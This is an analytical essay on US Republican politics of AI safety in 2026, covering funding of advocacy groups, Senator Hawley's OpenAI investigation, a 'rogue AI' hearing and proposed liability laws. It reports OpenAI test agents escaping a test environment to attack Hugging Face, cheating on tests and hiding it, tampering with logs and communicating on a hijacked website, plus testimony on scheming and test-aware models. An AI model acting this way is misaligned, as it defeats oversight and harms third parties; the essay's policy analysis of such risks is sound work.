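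The White House was irritated with Hawley partly because Trump's officials were increasingly convinced that he was preparing to run for president in 2028, according to Axios' *Hawley's moves toward 2028 bid annoy White House*. They pointed to his new anti-abortion group and his breaks with Trump over Medicaid cuts, war powers and state AI laws. People familiar with Hawley's thinking said that he would have to emphasise his disagreements with the administration if he wanted to challenge Vance for the nomination. Hawley's spokesperson declined to comment.

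Hawley's message was also popular. *Revolt over AI*, a Politico article (Benson and Atterbury, 2026), cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies that tested five statements about AI. Republican voters responded best to one from Pope Leo XIV and one from Hawley, who had said that AI was "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Statements from Sacks, Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen did worst. The institute shares many of Hawley's views, but other Republican politicians had evidently also concluded that their voters liked his message.

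Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, claiming that it had rushed ChatGPT to market. In South Carolina, Nancy Mace campaigned for governor on a one-year pause in building data centres. Governor Ron DeSantis warned of "a potential existential crisis for self-government", but he was talking about deepfakes and manipulation rather than human survival. Steinhauser said conservatives feared harm to children, job losses and the effects on families and communities. An AI industry lobbyist told Politico that the critics were reaching only "a very insulated group" and that many fears would fade once people saw how useful the tools were.

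Hawley was investigating Google in 2017 and working on AI bills in 2023, so ambition cannot explain why he took up the subject. Ambition may help explain why he talked a lot about children and electricity in 2026 but little about his own bill for testing frontier models, though a sincere politician who wanted to win a primary might have made the same choice.

### Who organises and pays for the campaigns

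The people who created Humans First were more worried about advanced AI than most of its later members seem to be. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Joe Allen began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organisation in January 2026, and the center gave it a start-up loan. Steinhauser recommended Kremer when the center wanted someone to lead its conservative wing. Both had been organisers in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Kremer had also helped get the permit for the Trump rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, so few people could question her loyalty to the president.

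Allen told Transformer that he had never been convinced AI would lead to collective ruin, but found the warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if they were exaggerated. He left Humans First after the April relaunch because he did not want to belong to a partisan group.

Opponents call the organisation "astroturf", a campaign that wealthy donors disguise as a grassroots movement. Jordan Schachtel, a writer who advises a group that opposes AI regulation, argues in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists set it up to win conservatives' support for regulation by institutions that have no conservative members. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, claimed that the wider movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years and hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover", the Washington Examiner reported. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien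 attacked Humans First for organising protests against data centres through a left-wing network.

Sacks had made a broader version of the charge in November 2025. He blamed "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy for the fact that only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 83 per cent in China, according to Fortune (2025). The two countries differ in so many ways that this gap is weak evidence of one donor's influence.

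The evidence about the origins of Humans First is much stronger. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Kremer confirmed to Transformer that her group had not repaid its loan from the center, but would not say how large the loan was. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked about other funders. Transformer gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the connection.

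Kremer replied that the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Open Philanthropy, and that he had not given to the center in several years. She said she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier. "I'm not for sale," she told the Washington Examiner. She said she got involved because of the growing number of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults commit crimes or kill themselves.

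Her denial is compatible with the loan, since money that Moskovitz gave the center years ago could have helped to fund the loan. But if effective altruists secretly controlled Humans First, it would probably have stayed closer to their concerns. Instead, it turned to protests against data centres and planned a bus tour against them for September. In October it proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Participants at a New Jersey protest that Transformer attended had come to oppose a local data centre and knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The accusation is therefore right about who started the group but much less convincing about who controls it now.

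Less is publicly known about who funds Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI. Axios and The Decoder reported that he had signed the letter, but neither named the group's donors.

Public First Action runs the largest of these campaigns. Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat who also leads ARI, founded the nonprofit. It has separate political committees to support Republicans, Democrats and candidates of either party, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). On 17 July it announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards. More than $7 million was for advertisements featuring Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

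Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million four days after it announced the conservative project. The first gift was a quarter of the $80 million the organisation raised by the end of June. Public First Action does not have to reveal who gave the rest. Anthropic (2026) prohibited any use of its donations to influence a candidate's election. But a gift that pays for public education can free other money for campaigning, and an advertisement about a senator's record may help him without asking anyone to vote for him. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's main political committee, which can spend it on elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

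Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would benefit itself, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large developer can afford tests whose cost might ruin a small competitor. But compulsory approval would also bind Anthropic, and the government had just taken the company's best models off the market. Anthropic's opponents have commercial interests too. Leading the Future, a network that opposes most AI regulation, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 from donors including OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to a report reproduced by the Office of Representative Lieu.

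Anthropic's stated reasons for donating were closer to a fear of losing control of AI than anything in Hawley's June op-ed. When it announced its first donation, Anthropic (2026) warned that powerful AI systems could act against their users' intentions and "out of the control" of those users. Hawley had asked Amodei in 2023 whether Google's investment gave it influence over Anthropic. In 2026, an organisation partly funded by Anthropic was paying for advertisements about Hawley.

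## July to October 2026: rogue AI agents and Hawley's response

In June 2026 Hawley was campaigning on jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers although nobody had told them to. This was much closer to loss of control than anything in his speeches that summer. By early October he had opened an investigation of OpenAI, pressed for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act and held a hearing on "rogue AI". He had also announced a new bill to make the companies pay, which had been his preferred remedy since 2023.

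### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when some of them left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter that the models did this "without any instructions to take those actions" (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

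METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with another research group, Redwood Research. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Painter also said that the agents had found ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and spent days hiding it, and that the attack was "just an offshoot" of that effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says OpenAI had not approved the message board.

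The agents plainly acted against their developer's intentions, but it is less clear whether people were unable to stop them. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week. If so, OpenAI could not have stepped in to stop it during that time. But OpenAI evidently regained control, so the incident falls well short of the strictest definitions of loss of control. It was probably a "deviation" on the scale of Stix and colleagues. The attempts at concealment are more worrying than the damage, because a more capable system that hid its actions as persistently could be much harder to catch in time.

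There were other incidents that summer. Casar's office also mentioned tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol twice took actions that their task did not require and that involved real outside accounts and services. In September a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) described nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had taken over the site and used it to communicate with each other for weeks.

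### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

Hawley chaired the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management. On 9 September he opened an investigation into OpenAI with a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman. He called the company "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its August report. He asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, and for a wide range of internal documents.

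He also wrote that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI", and cited three Anthropic researchers who had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hawley's June op-ed contained no such warning. In May 2023 he had heard similar warnings at Altman's hearing but left them off his list of dangers. He now cited one as a reason for a formal investigation, though he attributed the estimate to the researchers without endorsing it.

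The accusation that OpenAI acted recklessly depended on the agents being dangerous, because letting a harmless test continue would not be reckless. In this case, Hawley's old suspicion of technology companies and a concern about controlling AI both led him to ask who at OpenAI knew, when they knew, and why they carried on.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI replied that it had carried out "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report. Hawley partly answered this in his letter, writing that the outside auditors had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. Blumenthal was more specific in his own letter to Altman, also on 9 September. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and given METR and Redwood data on only one week of the agents' activity.

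Publishing some details of a break-in could help criminals repeat it, so a company has a good reason to withhold them from the public. That reason is much weaker for withholding them from auditors or a Senate subcommittee, which could read them in confidence. It is weaker still for limiting the period that auditors may examine, if the agents had been active for longer than that.

### The demand for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act

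The following week, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, their bill to require developers to join a government testing programme before releasing the most powerful models. They wrote that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do, Solender reports. They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

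The incident was good evidence for that last claim, since the trouble began in an evaluation run by the developer. It was weaker evidence for S. 2938 itself, because the bill restricts release and OpenAI was running the agents for its own tests. The programme might have examined GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had begun to release in restricted form in June, but the July experiment would not have needed its approval. The senators could have used the incident to argue for extending the bill to models that a company uses internally, which would have closed the gap that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had found a year earlier.

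Their timing was also poor. Speaker Mike Johnson had indicated the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the November election, and he warned against rules that would "smother American innovation". So a Senate vote in September could not have produced a law before the election, but it could have forced senators to take a public position while the incident was still in the news. That may have been reason enough to ask for one.

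### What the witnesses said about control

Hawley held his hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September. He had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived five days before the hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

Painter described the July incident and called for companies to disclose more about what their models can do and what goes wrong with them, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the panel's senior Democrat, thought many incidents might never become public. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports testimony that no law requires AI companies to reveal when hackers or hostile powers have exploited their frontier models.

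Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, dealt most directly with the risk of losing control. He said researchers already see "scheming" in the models they study. He warned that models are getting better at recognising safety tests and may behave well only while they think someone is watching. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports his prediction that misaligned agents could become "competent schemers" able to avoid being shut down. He called the recent incidents "warning shots".

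Hobbhahn's main proposal was "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers would have the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. This would address the weakness of S. 2938, because the evaluators would be inside the company before it released anything. He also wanted companies to preserve human-readable records of a model's reasoning. When Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI was from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." A year earlier, researchers studying an OpenAI model could not fully understand its reasoning, which was not entirely in English. Hobbhahn said that training another model to translate such reasoning would be "a very brittle solution".

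Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, was more concerned about the next few years. He said that AI already writes almost all of the leading companies' code, and that future groups of agents could be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that companies would end up with AI systems "in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", with less and less human supervision. According to 葉, he saw a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He wanted them to disclose incident logs and how much computing power they devote to safety research, and suggested that Congress might limit the resources they spend on AI that improves itself.

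Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, testified about people misusing AI. In his example, from Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system guided a human attacker towards the network that runs a water utility's equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", and that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. Better security would help against both criminals using AI and AI acting by itself, but it would not make the AI easier to control.

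The fifth witness, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, discussed who should pay.

LaCasse reports that Hawley was unsure whether AI would ever lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents. He listed recent attacks on the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission. He was angriest about the companies' response. He said that as soon as executives admit their product is out of control, their next words are, "But we're not responsible for it."

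He also attacked them for seeking an exemption from antitrust law, the law against collusion and monopoly. He said, in substance, that they should get no exemption, no further chance to collude and no role in writing the rules. An exemption could help rival developers agree to slow down together, which antitrust law might otherwise prevent, but it could also help them fix prices or shut out competitors. A senator concerned only with loss of control might have considered a narrow exemption for safety agreements, but Hawley did not want any exemption.

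### The Republican reply about China

Most of the other Republicans on the panel were more worried about losing to China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about the technology and wanted stronger safeguards, but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." President Trump held a similar view. Ashley Moody of Florida asked more about fraud, harm to children and ways to make companies report incidents.

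Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the concern. He thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because American limits that China did not share could leave the United States behind. Badly designed safeguards can also lead defenders to use a competitor's models. The senators who had written to the administration in August noted that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July attack, because American models' safety restrictions made them refuse too much of the work.

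Gallego doubted that China would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society that it controls so tightly. This is a reasonable view of the government's motives, but the government could still fail, because keeping an AI system under control takes different skills from censoring social media. Kokotajlo instead answered that slowing AI-driven research in America would also slow China's progress. That would be true to the extent that Chinese developers learn from or copy American advances.

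Ernst's objection applies to a pause, which Hawley was not proposing. He wanted companies to pay for damage their agents caused. They could keep building at full speed if they accepted that risk, and careful companies would face less of it. The cost of lawsuits could still slow American developers somewhat, and American courts would struggle to collect damages from Chinese developers. This is a reason to design the liability carefully, but it is a much weaker objection than Ernst's objection to a pause.

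### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 29 September, the day before the hearing, Hawley said he would introduce a bill on hacking by AI agents. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on 1 October as the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill is separate from the AI AGENT Act, which Mark Warner introduced in July.

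Reports disagree about whether the senators had introduced the bill by then. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while Roll Call called the bill "upcoming" and LaCasse wrote that they planned to introduce it. Hawley's release used the word "announced", which fits either account.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉, its provisions are as follows:

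1. **Operators.** Someone who runs an agent would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly letting it cause hacking damage recklessly. Roll Call describes this more simply as liability for reckless deployment.
2. **Developers.** A company that builds an agent would face the same liability if it knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it.
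3. **Prosecutors.** The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire in hacking crimes.

Murphy said that executives could go to jail. Hawley defended civil liability with the same reason he had given for the right to sue in 2023. He told the hearing that an agent is a product and that "if you break it, you pay for it". If a company recklessly makes an agent that shuts down a hospital's emergency room or a bank, he said, the people who made it should be responsible.

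In a repeat of the July incident, OpenAI would be both the developer and the operator. It could hardly deny knowing that its agents might hack, since it was testing them for that. The case would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. Prosecutors would point to how long it took anyone to notice and to the decision to continue testing. OpenAI would reply that it had built an isolated environment and that nobody had seen agents behave like this before. That second defence would be much weaker the next time, which is one way a law like this could make the industry more careful. The criminal provisions could not apply to the original incident, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish acts that were not crimes at the time.

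On 7 October Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, followed the same logic in proposing a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This matters because the victims of a runaway agent may never have used it or signed a contract with the company that built it.

### How liability could prevent a loss of control

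Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Without it, "society is left to pay the costs of companies' decisions", according to a summary that the Senate Judiciary Committee published for Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act. If spending $20 million on monitoring cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it would prevent $40 million of damage on average. A company that had to pay for all the damage would therefore gain an average of $20 million by monitoring, while a company that paid for none of it would save $20 million by not monitoring.

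Liability has an advantage over detailed regulation because officials do not have to predict how an agent will fail, and the company, which knows its systems best, decides how to prevent it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties made this argument about incentives at the hearing. But the argument assumes that the company can pay, that a court can assign responsibility, and that compensation after the harm is worth something. All three assumptions could be false in a serious loss of control.

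A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and could halve that chance for $100 million. The precaution prevents $250 million of expected damage, so it is well worth buying. But bankruptcy limits the company's own loss to $100 billion, so the precaution saves it only $50 million, and a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

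Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not careless, does not solve this problem, because the company still has only $100 billion. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers were willing to cover such a large risk and checked the company's precautions first. Murphy's threat of prison helps too, since an executive cannot escape a prison sentence by declaring bankruptcy. Prior approval avoids the problem because the company must take the precaution before it may go ahead, however much it could pay afterwards.

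Hacking laws assume a human hacker. Ohm told the hearing that prosecutors often have to prove intent, and no person seems to have intended the July attack. The words "should have known" in the Hawley–Murphy bill would largely fix this for developers, because a prosecutor could win by showing carelessness. But sending people to prison for carelessness is harsher than making their company pay for it, and juries might be reluctant to convict engineers for something that surprised the whole field.

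The phrase "reasonable precautions" leaves another gap. Hobbhahn testified that researchers have no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning they cannot read. If that is still true when an agent escapes, its developer may have taken every known precaution. The developer would then probably owe nothing under the bill, even though its decision to build the agent caused the damage.

Ohm proposed strict liability for serious physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would have to pay for such harm caused by their agents however careful they had been, so those that could not control their agents might run fewer of them or wait for better methods. He also suggested letting victims sue AI companies under the hacking law. One objection is that strict liability would punish careful developers for bad luck and might drive useful products off the market. Covering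 only the harms Ohm listed reduces that risk, but it might exclude an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which apparently hurt nobody physically.

Opponents of new liability laws can reply that courts are already dealing with the question. Reason (2025) noted that two lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots could soon clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care. Ohm agreed that existing law on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might cover rogue agents, but he told Liu that relying on it would mean "a lot of confusing case law" and that a clear statute would be better. A company deciding today how much to spend on monitoring would also struggle to plan for a duty that judges may not define for years.

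Even under strict liability, a victim still has to prove whose agent did the damage, which can be hard. The July agents tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. If later agents get better at this, the companies that lose control most completely may be the hardest to sue. Painter's and Kokotajlo's proposals for disclosure would therefore make liability more effective, in addition to anything regulators might learn from the reports.

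Strict liability changes only who pays after harm occurs, so it does nothing about harm that cannot be undone. Money can repair a bank's computers, but it cannot bring back patients who died when a hospital lost power. In the worst case, human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or pay. Fear of a lawsuit is also unlikely to change the plans of executives who are not deterred by the prospect of their own deaths.

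Liability for smaller accidents could still make a catastrophe less likely if both have the same causes. A company that has paid heavily for failing to watch its test agents will probably watch the next ones more closely. Liability helps less if a dangerous system behaves perfectly until it is strong enough to resist correction, as Hobbhahn's warning about competent schemers suggests it might, because there would be no small accidents to learn from.

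Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the July incident. The group did not ask for damages, but for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Such an order would give the company another reason to be careful, but OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and it could comply only as far as it could control them.

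The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would deal with that problem more directly. It would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or limit dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. In July, a kill switch would have helped only after someone knew that a model needed to be shut down.

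Prior approval is the best available answer to irreversible harm, because the government can refuse permission before the harm happens. But the usual version, approval before release, would have come too late in July, when the agents escaped during a test. An approval rule meant to prevent a loss of control would have to apply before a company runs thousands of capable agents on its own computers. It would also have to require testing many agents together, since the July agents coordinated and a test of one agent could easily have missed this. If models can recognise a test, a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, so developers should still have to pay for harm caused by approved models.

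## September to December 2026: Trump's dismissal of AI danger and the Republican split

On 14 September 2026, five days after Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". On 29 September he signed a voluntary safety agreement with executives whose warnings he had ridiculed. More than a dozen Republicans in Congress said they took the danger seriously, while others suspected AI companies of frightening the public for profit. By mid-November the party had lost its Senate majority, and Hawley was calling for a halt to new data centres.

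### The "hoax" posts

Trump was responding to several days of alarm from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, 27, had quit a well-paid job at Anthropic because he believed the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI tied to human values, agreed with him and put the odds of human extinction above 10 per cent. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk supported him.

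In his posts, Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called another hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, agreed with him that the alarm was excessive when Trump phoned during a podcast recording. Vice President Vance and Speaker Mike Johnson also backed the president, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026). But Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reported that officials were privately divided over whether to rein in AI.

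Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This fits poorly with calling the danger a hoax, since a guardrail is useful only if there is something to guard against. He also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. So he accepted that the government should sometimes restrain an AI company, as it had in June with export controls. But he insists that he alone should have the authority to regulate AI, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026).

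Relying on the president would be a weak defence against a loss of control. OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice an attack by its own agents in July, and a president would learn of such an attack even later. A law would also bind both him and his successor, who might have different views.

Johnson defended the posts by interpreting them narrowly. He said the president was only telling people that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", as quoted in Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). But Hubinger had put the odds of everyone dying at somewhat more than one in ten, rather than predicting it. A person can reject a forecast of certain doom and still think that a much smaller risk than Hubinger's estimate justifies a law.

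### What the companies signed on 29 September

Two weeks later Trump and Johnson invited the industry's leaders to the White House. Trump signed an agreement with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the agreement's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

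The document has four voluntary points. Companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an independent outside auditor to check whether those controls worked. Each company's board would have a committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports. The signatories added that over time it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

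The arrangement resembles how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and a regulator inspects the auditors. Trump called the AI agreement "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment rather than a fine. Accountants also have settled rules for judging a company's books, while nobody has equivalent rules for judging controls on AI agents. Researchers told Hawley's subcommittee the next day that they could not reliably monitor models whose reasoning they could not read.

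If the agreement had been in force in July, an auditor might have warned OpenAI's board beforehand that the company was running thousands of agents without watching them closely. But neither the auditor nor the government could have stopped the test. If OpenAI could set the terms of the audit, as Blumenthal accused it of doing after the attack, the auditor might never have seen the problem.

Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The companies have a reason to expose each other's failures, since a scandal at one sends customers to its rivals, but they also have a reason to keep quiet, because any scandal could bring regulation on them all.

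Amodei has given money to a political network that supports AI safeguards, and Brockman to one that opposes most AI regulation. The fact that both could sign the agreement suggests that it settled little between them. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to take them. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Earlier that day, at the launch of a government chatbot, Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so when he or his officials praise superintelligence, they may be referring to AI no more advanced than the chatbot. The statement that Bannon signed in 2025 uses the term much more narrowly.

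### Republicans who said the danger was real

The television network MS NOW found more than a dozen Republican lawmakers who took the risks seriously. Raw Story reported that Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier". A dozen is only about one in twenty of the Republicans in Congress, but few of them normally contradict the president on the record, especially seven weeks before an election.

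Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the most direct, saying "It's not a hoax" and advising anyone telling the president otherwise to look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. In July 2025, Tillis had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws. He evidently could want fewer state laws and still believe AI was dangerous, which is another reason not to treat the 99–1 vote as a measure of how much Republicans feared AI.

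John Kennedy of Louisiana described loss of control more plainly than Hawley usually does. He spoke of "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". This could happen even if no company were greedy or politically biased.

But people who agreed about the danger did not necessarily want Congress to act. Ralph Norman of South Carolina told MS NOW that the concerns were not a hoax, but when another reporter asked whether Congress should legislate before the end of the year, he replied, "It's too complex a subject." *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) also quotes Jimmy Patronis of Florida, who said AI "needs a kill switch" but doubted that Congress knew enough to write good rules. Patronis preferred to repeal Section 230's protection for online platforms. That would do little about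 a runaway agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, because Section 230 concerns liability for what users post online.

Jay Obernolte of California had defended the moratorium in 2025 and was now the lead Republican on a broad bill called the FRONTIER Act. He wanted to move quickly because he feared a "Chernobyl moment" that would hurt people before Congress acted. He also said he believed Trump had been attacking excessive regulation, not all oversight, a charitable reading that let him press for a law without contradicting the president.

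Mike Lawler of New York and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed a narrower bill on rogue agents. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, set out how an organisation can:

- identify every AI agent on its network
- verify where each agent came from
- monitor the agents as they work
- cut off any that look suspicious

Such standards might have helped Hugging Face notice and block OpenAI's agents in July, but they would not have kept the agents inside OpenAI's test environment. The bill would improve defences against escaped agents, however they got out, but it would not help developers control them.

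### Thune, Johnson and the case for a light touch

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, saw "potential consequential risks" in AI and told reporters that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me". But Kight and colleagues report that he wanted a "light touch", said some people always talk about the worst case, and pointed to the race with China. Thune had once chaired the commerce committee and had worked on AI legislation for years. He was closer to Hawley than to Trump in thinking that Congress has a job to do, though his preference for limited action was nearer to Trump's position.

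Johnson was more doubtful that Congress needed to act. He said it "may need to do something", but that existing guardrails and corporate responsibility already did a good deal. He also argued that members of Congress were not the experts because they were not in the laboratories. He had said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot.

Lack of expertise is a problem for a legislature, but it does not clearly favour voluntary rules. Congress is not expert in aircraft design either, so it created an agency that employs engineers and can ground an aeroplane. If safety is left to the companies, the people making the decisions will understand the models, but they will also lose money when they delay a release.

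### Distrusting the companies and disbelieving their warnings

Some Republicans thought AI companies were using the warnings to benefit themselves. Ted Cruz told a reporter that he saw "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning attempts to use government to gain profits they could not earn by competing. Rick Scott of Florida said businesses often asked him for regulation when he was governor, which he took to mean "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), which published these interviews, described Republicans who trusted the technology but distrusted the companies that make it.

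In the House, Brad Knott of North Carolina objected to big businesses that use "big government to suppress competition". Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, asked why executives who were "crying gloom and doom" did not stop the work at their own companies.

A reasonable answer to Downing's question is that a company that stops alone loses customers and talent to rivals that continue, and the danger remains. Executives could therefore sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still be unwilling to stop first. But most of them could have done more on their own. OpenAI showed that a company can choose to slow down when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting.

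Cruz's and Trump's suspicions are also hard to reconcile. Trump asked why any industry would request regulation that would drive it "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Cruz thought the same companies wanted regulation because it would protect their lead. Companies trying to make money would have little reason to request rules that would bankrupt them. If Cruz was right that they would benefit, strict rules would not ruin the industry, and much of Trump's case against them would fail.

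The populist right had spent years telling voters not to believe technology executives, who were now making many of the most alarming statements about losing control of AI. A voter who took the populists' advice could reasonably conclude that the danger was invented, nearly the opposite of what Bannon wanted voters to think.

Distrust is a good reason to give the companies' word less weight, but it should not affect evidence that does not depend on them. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that today's agents are seriously dangerous. He also thinks executives would issue warnings 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 80 per cent of the time if it were not, because regulation suits them anyway. A warning should raise his estimate only to about 11 per cent.

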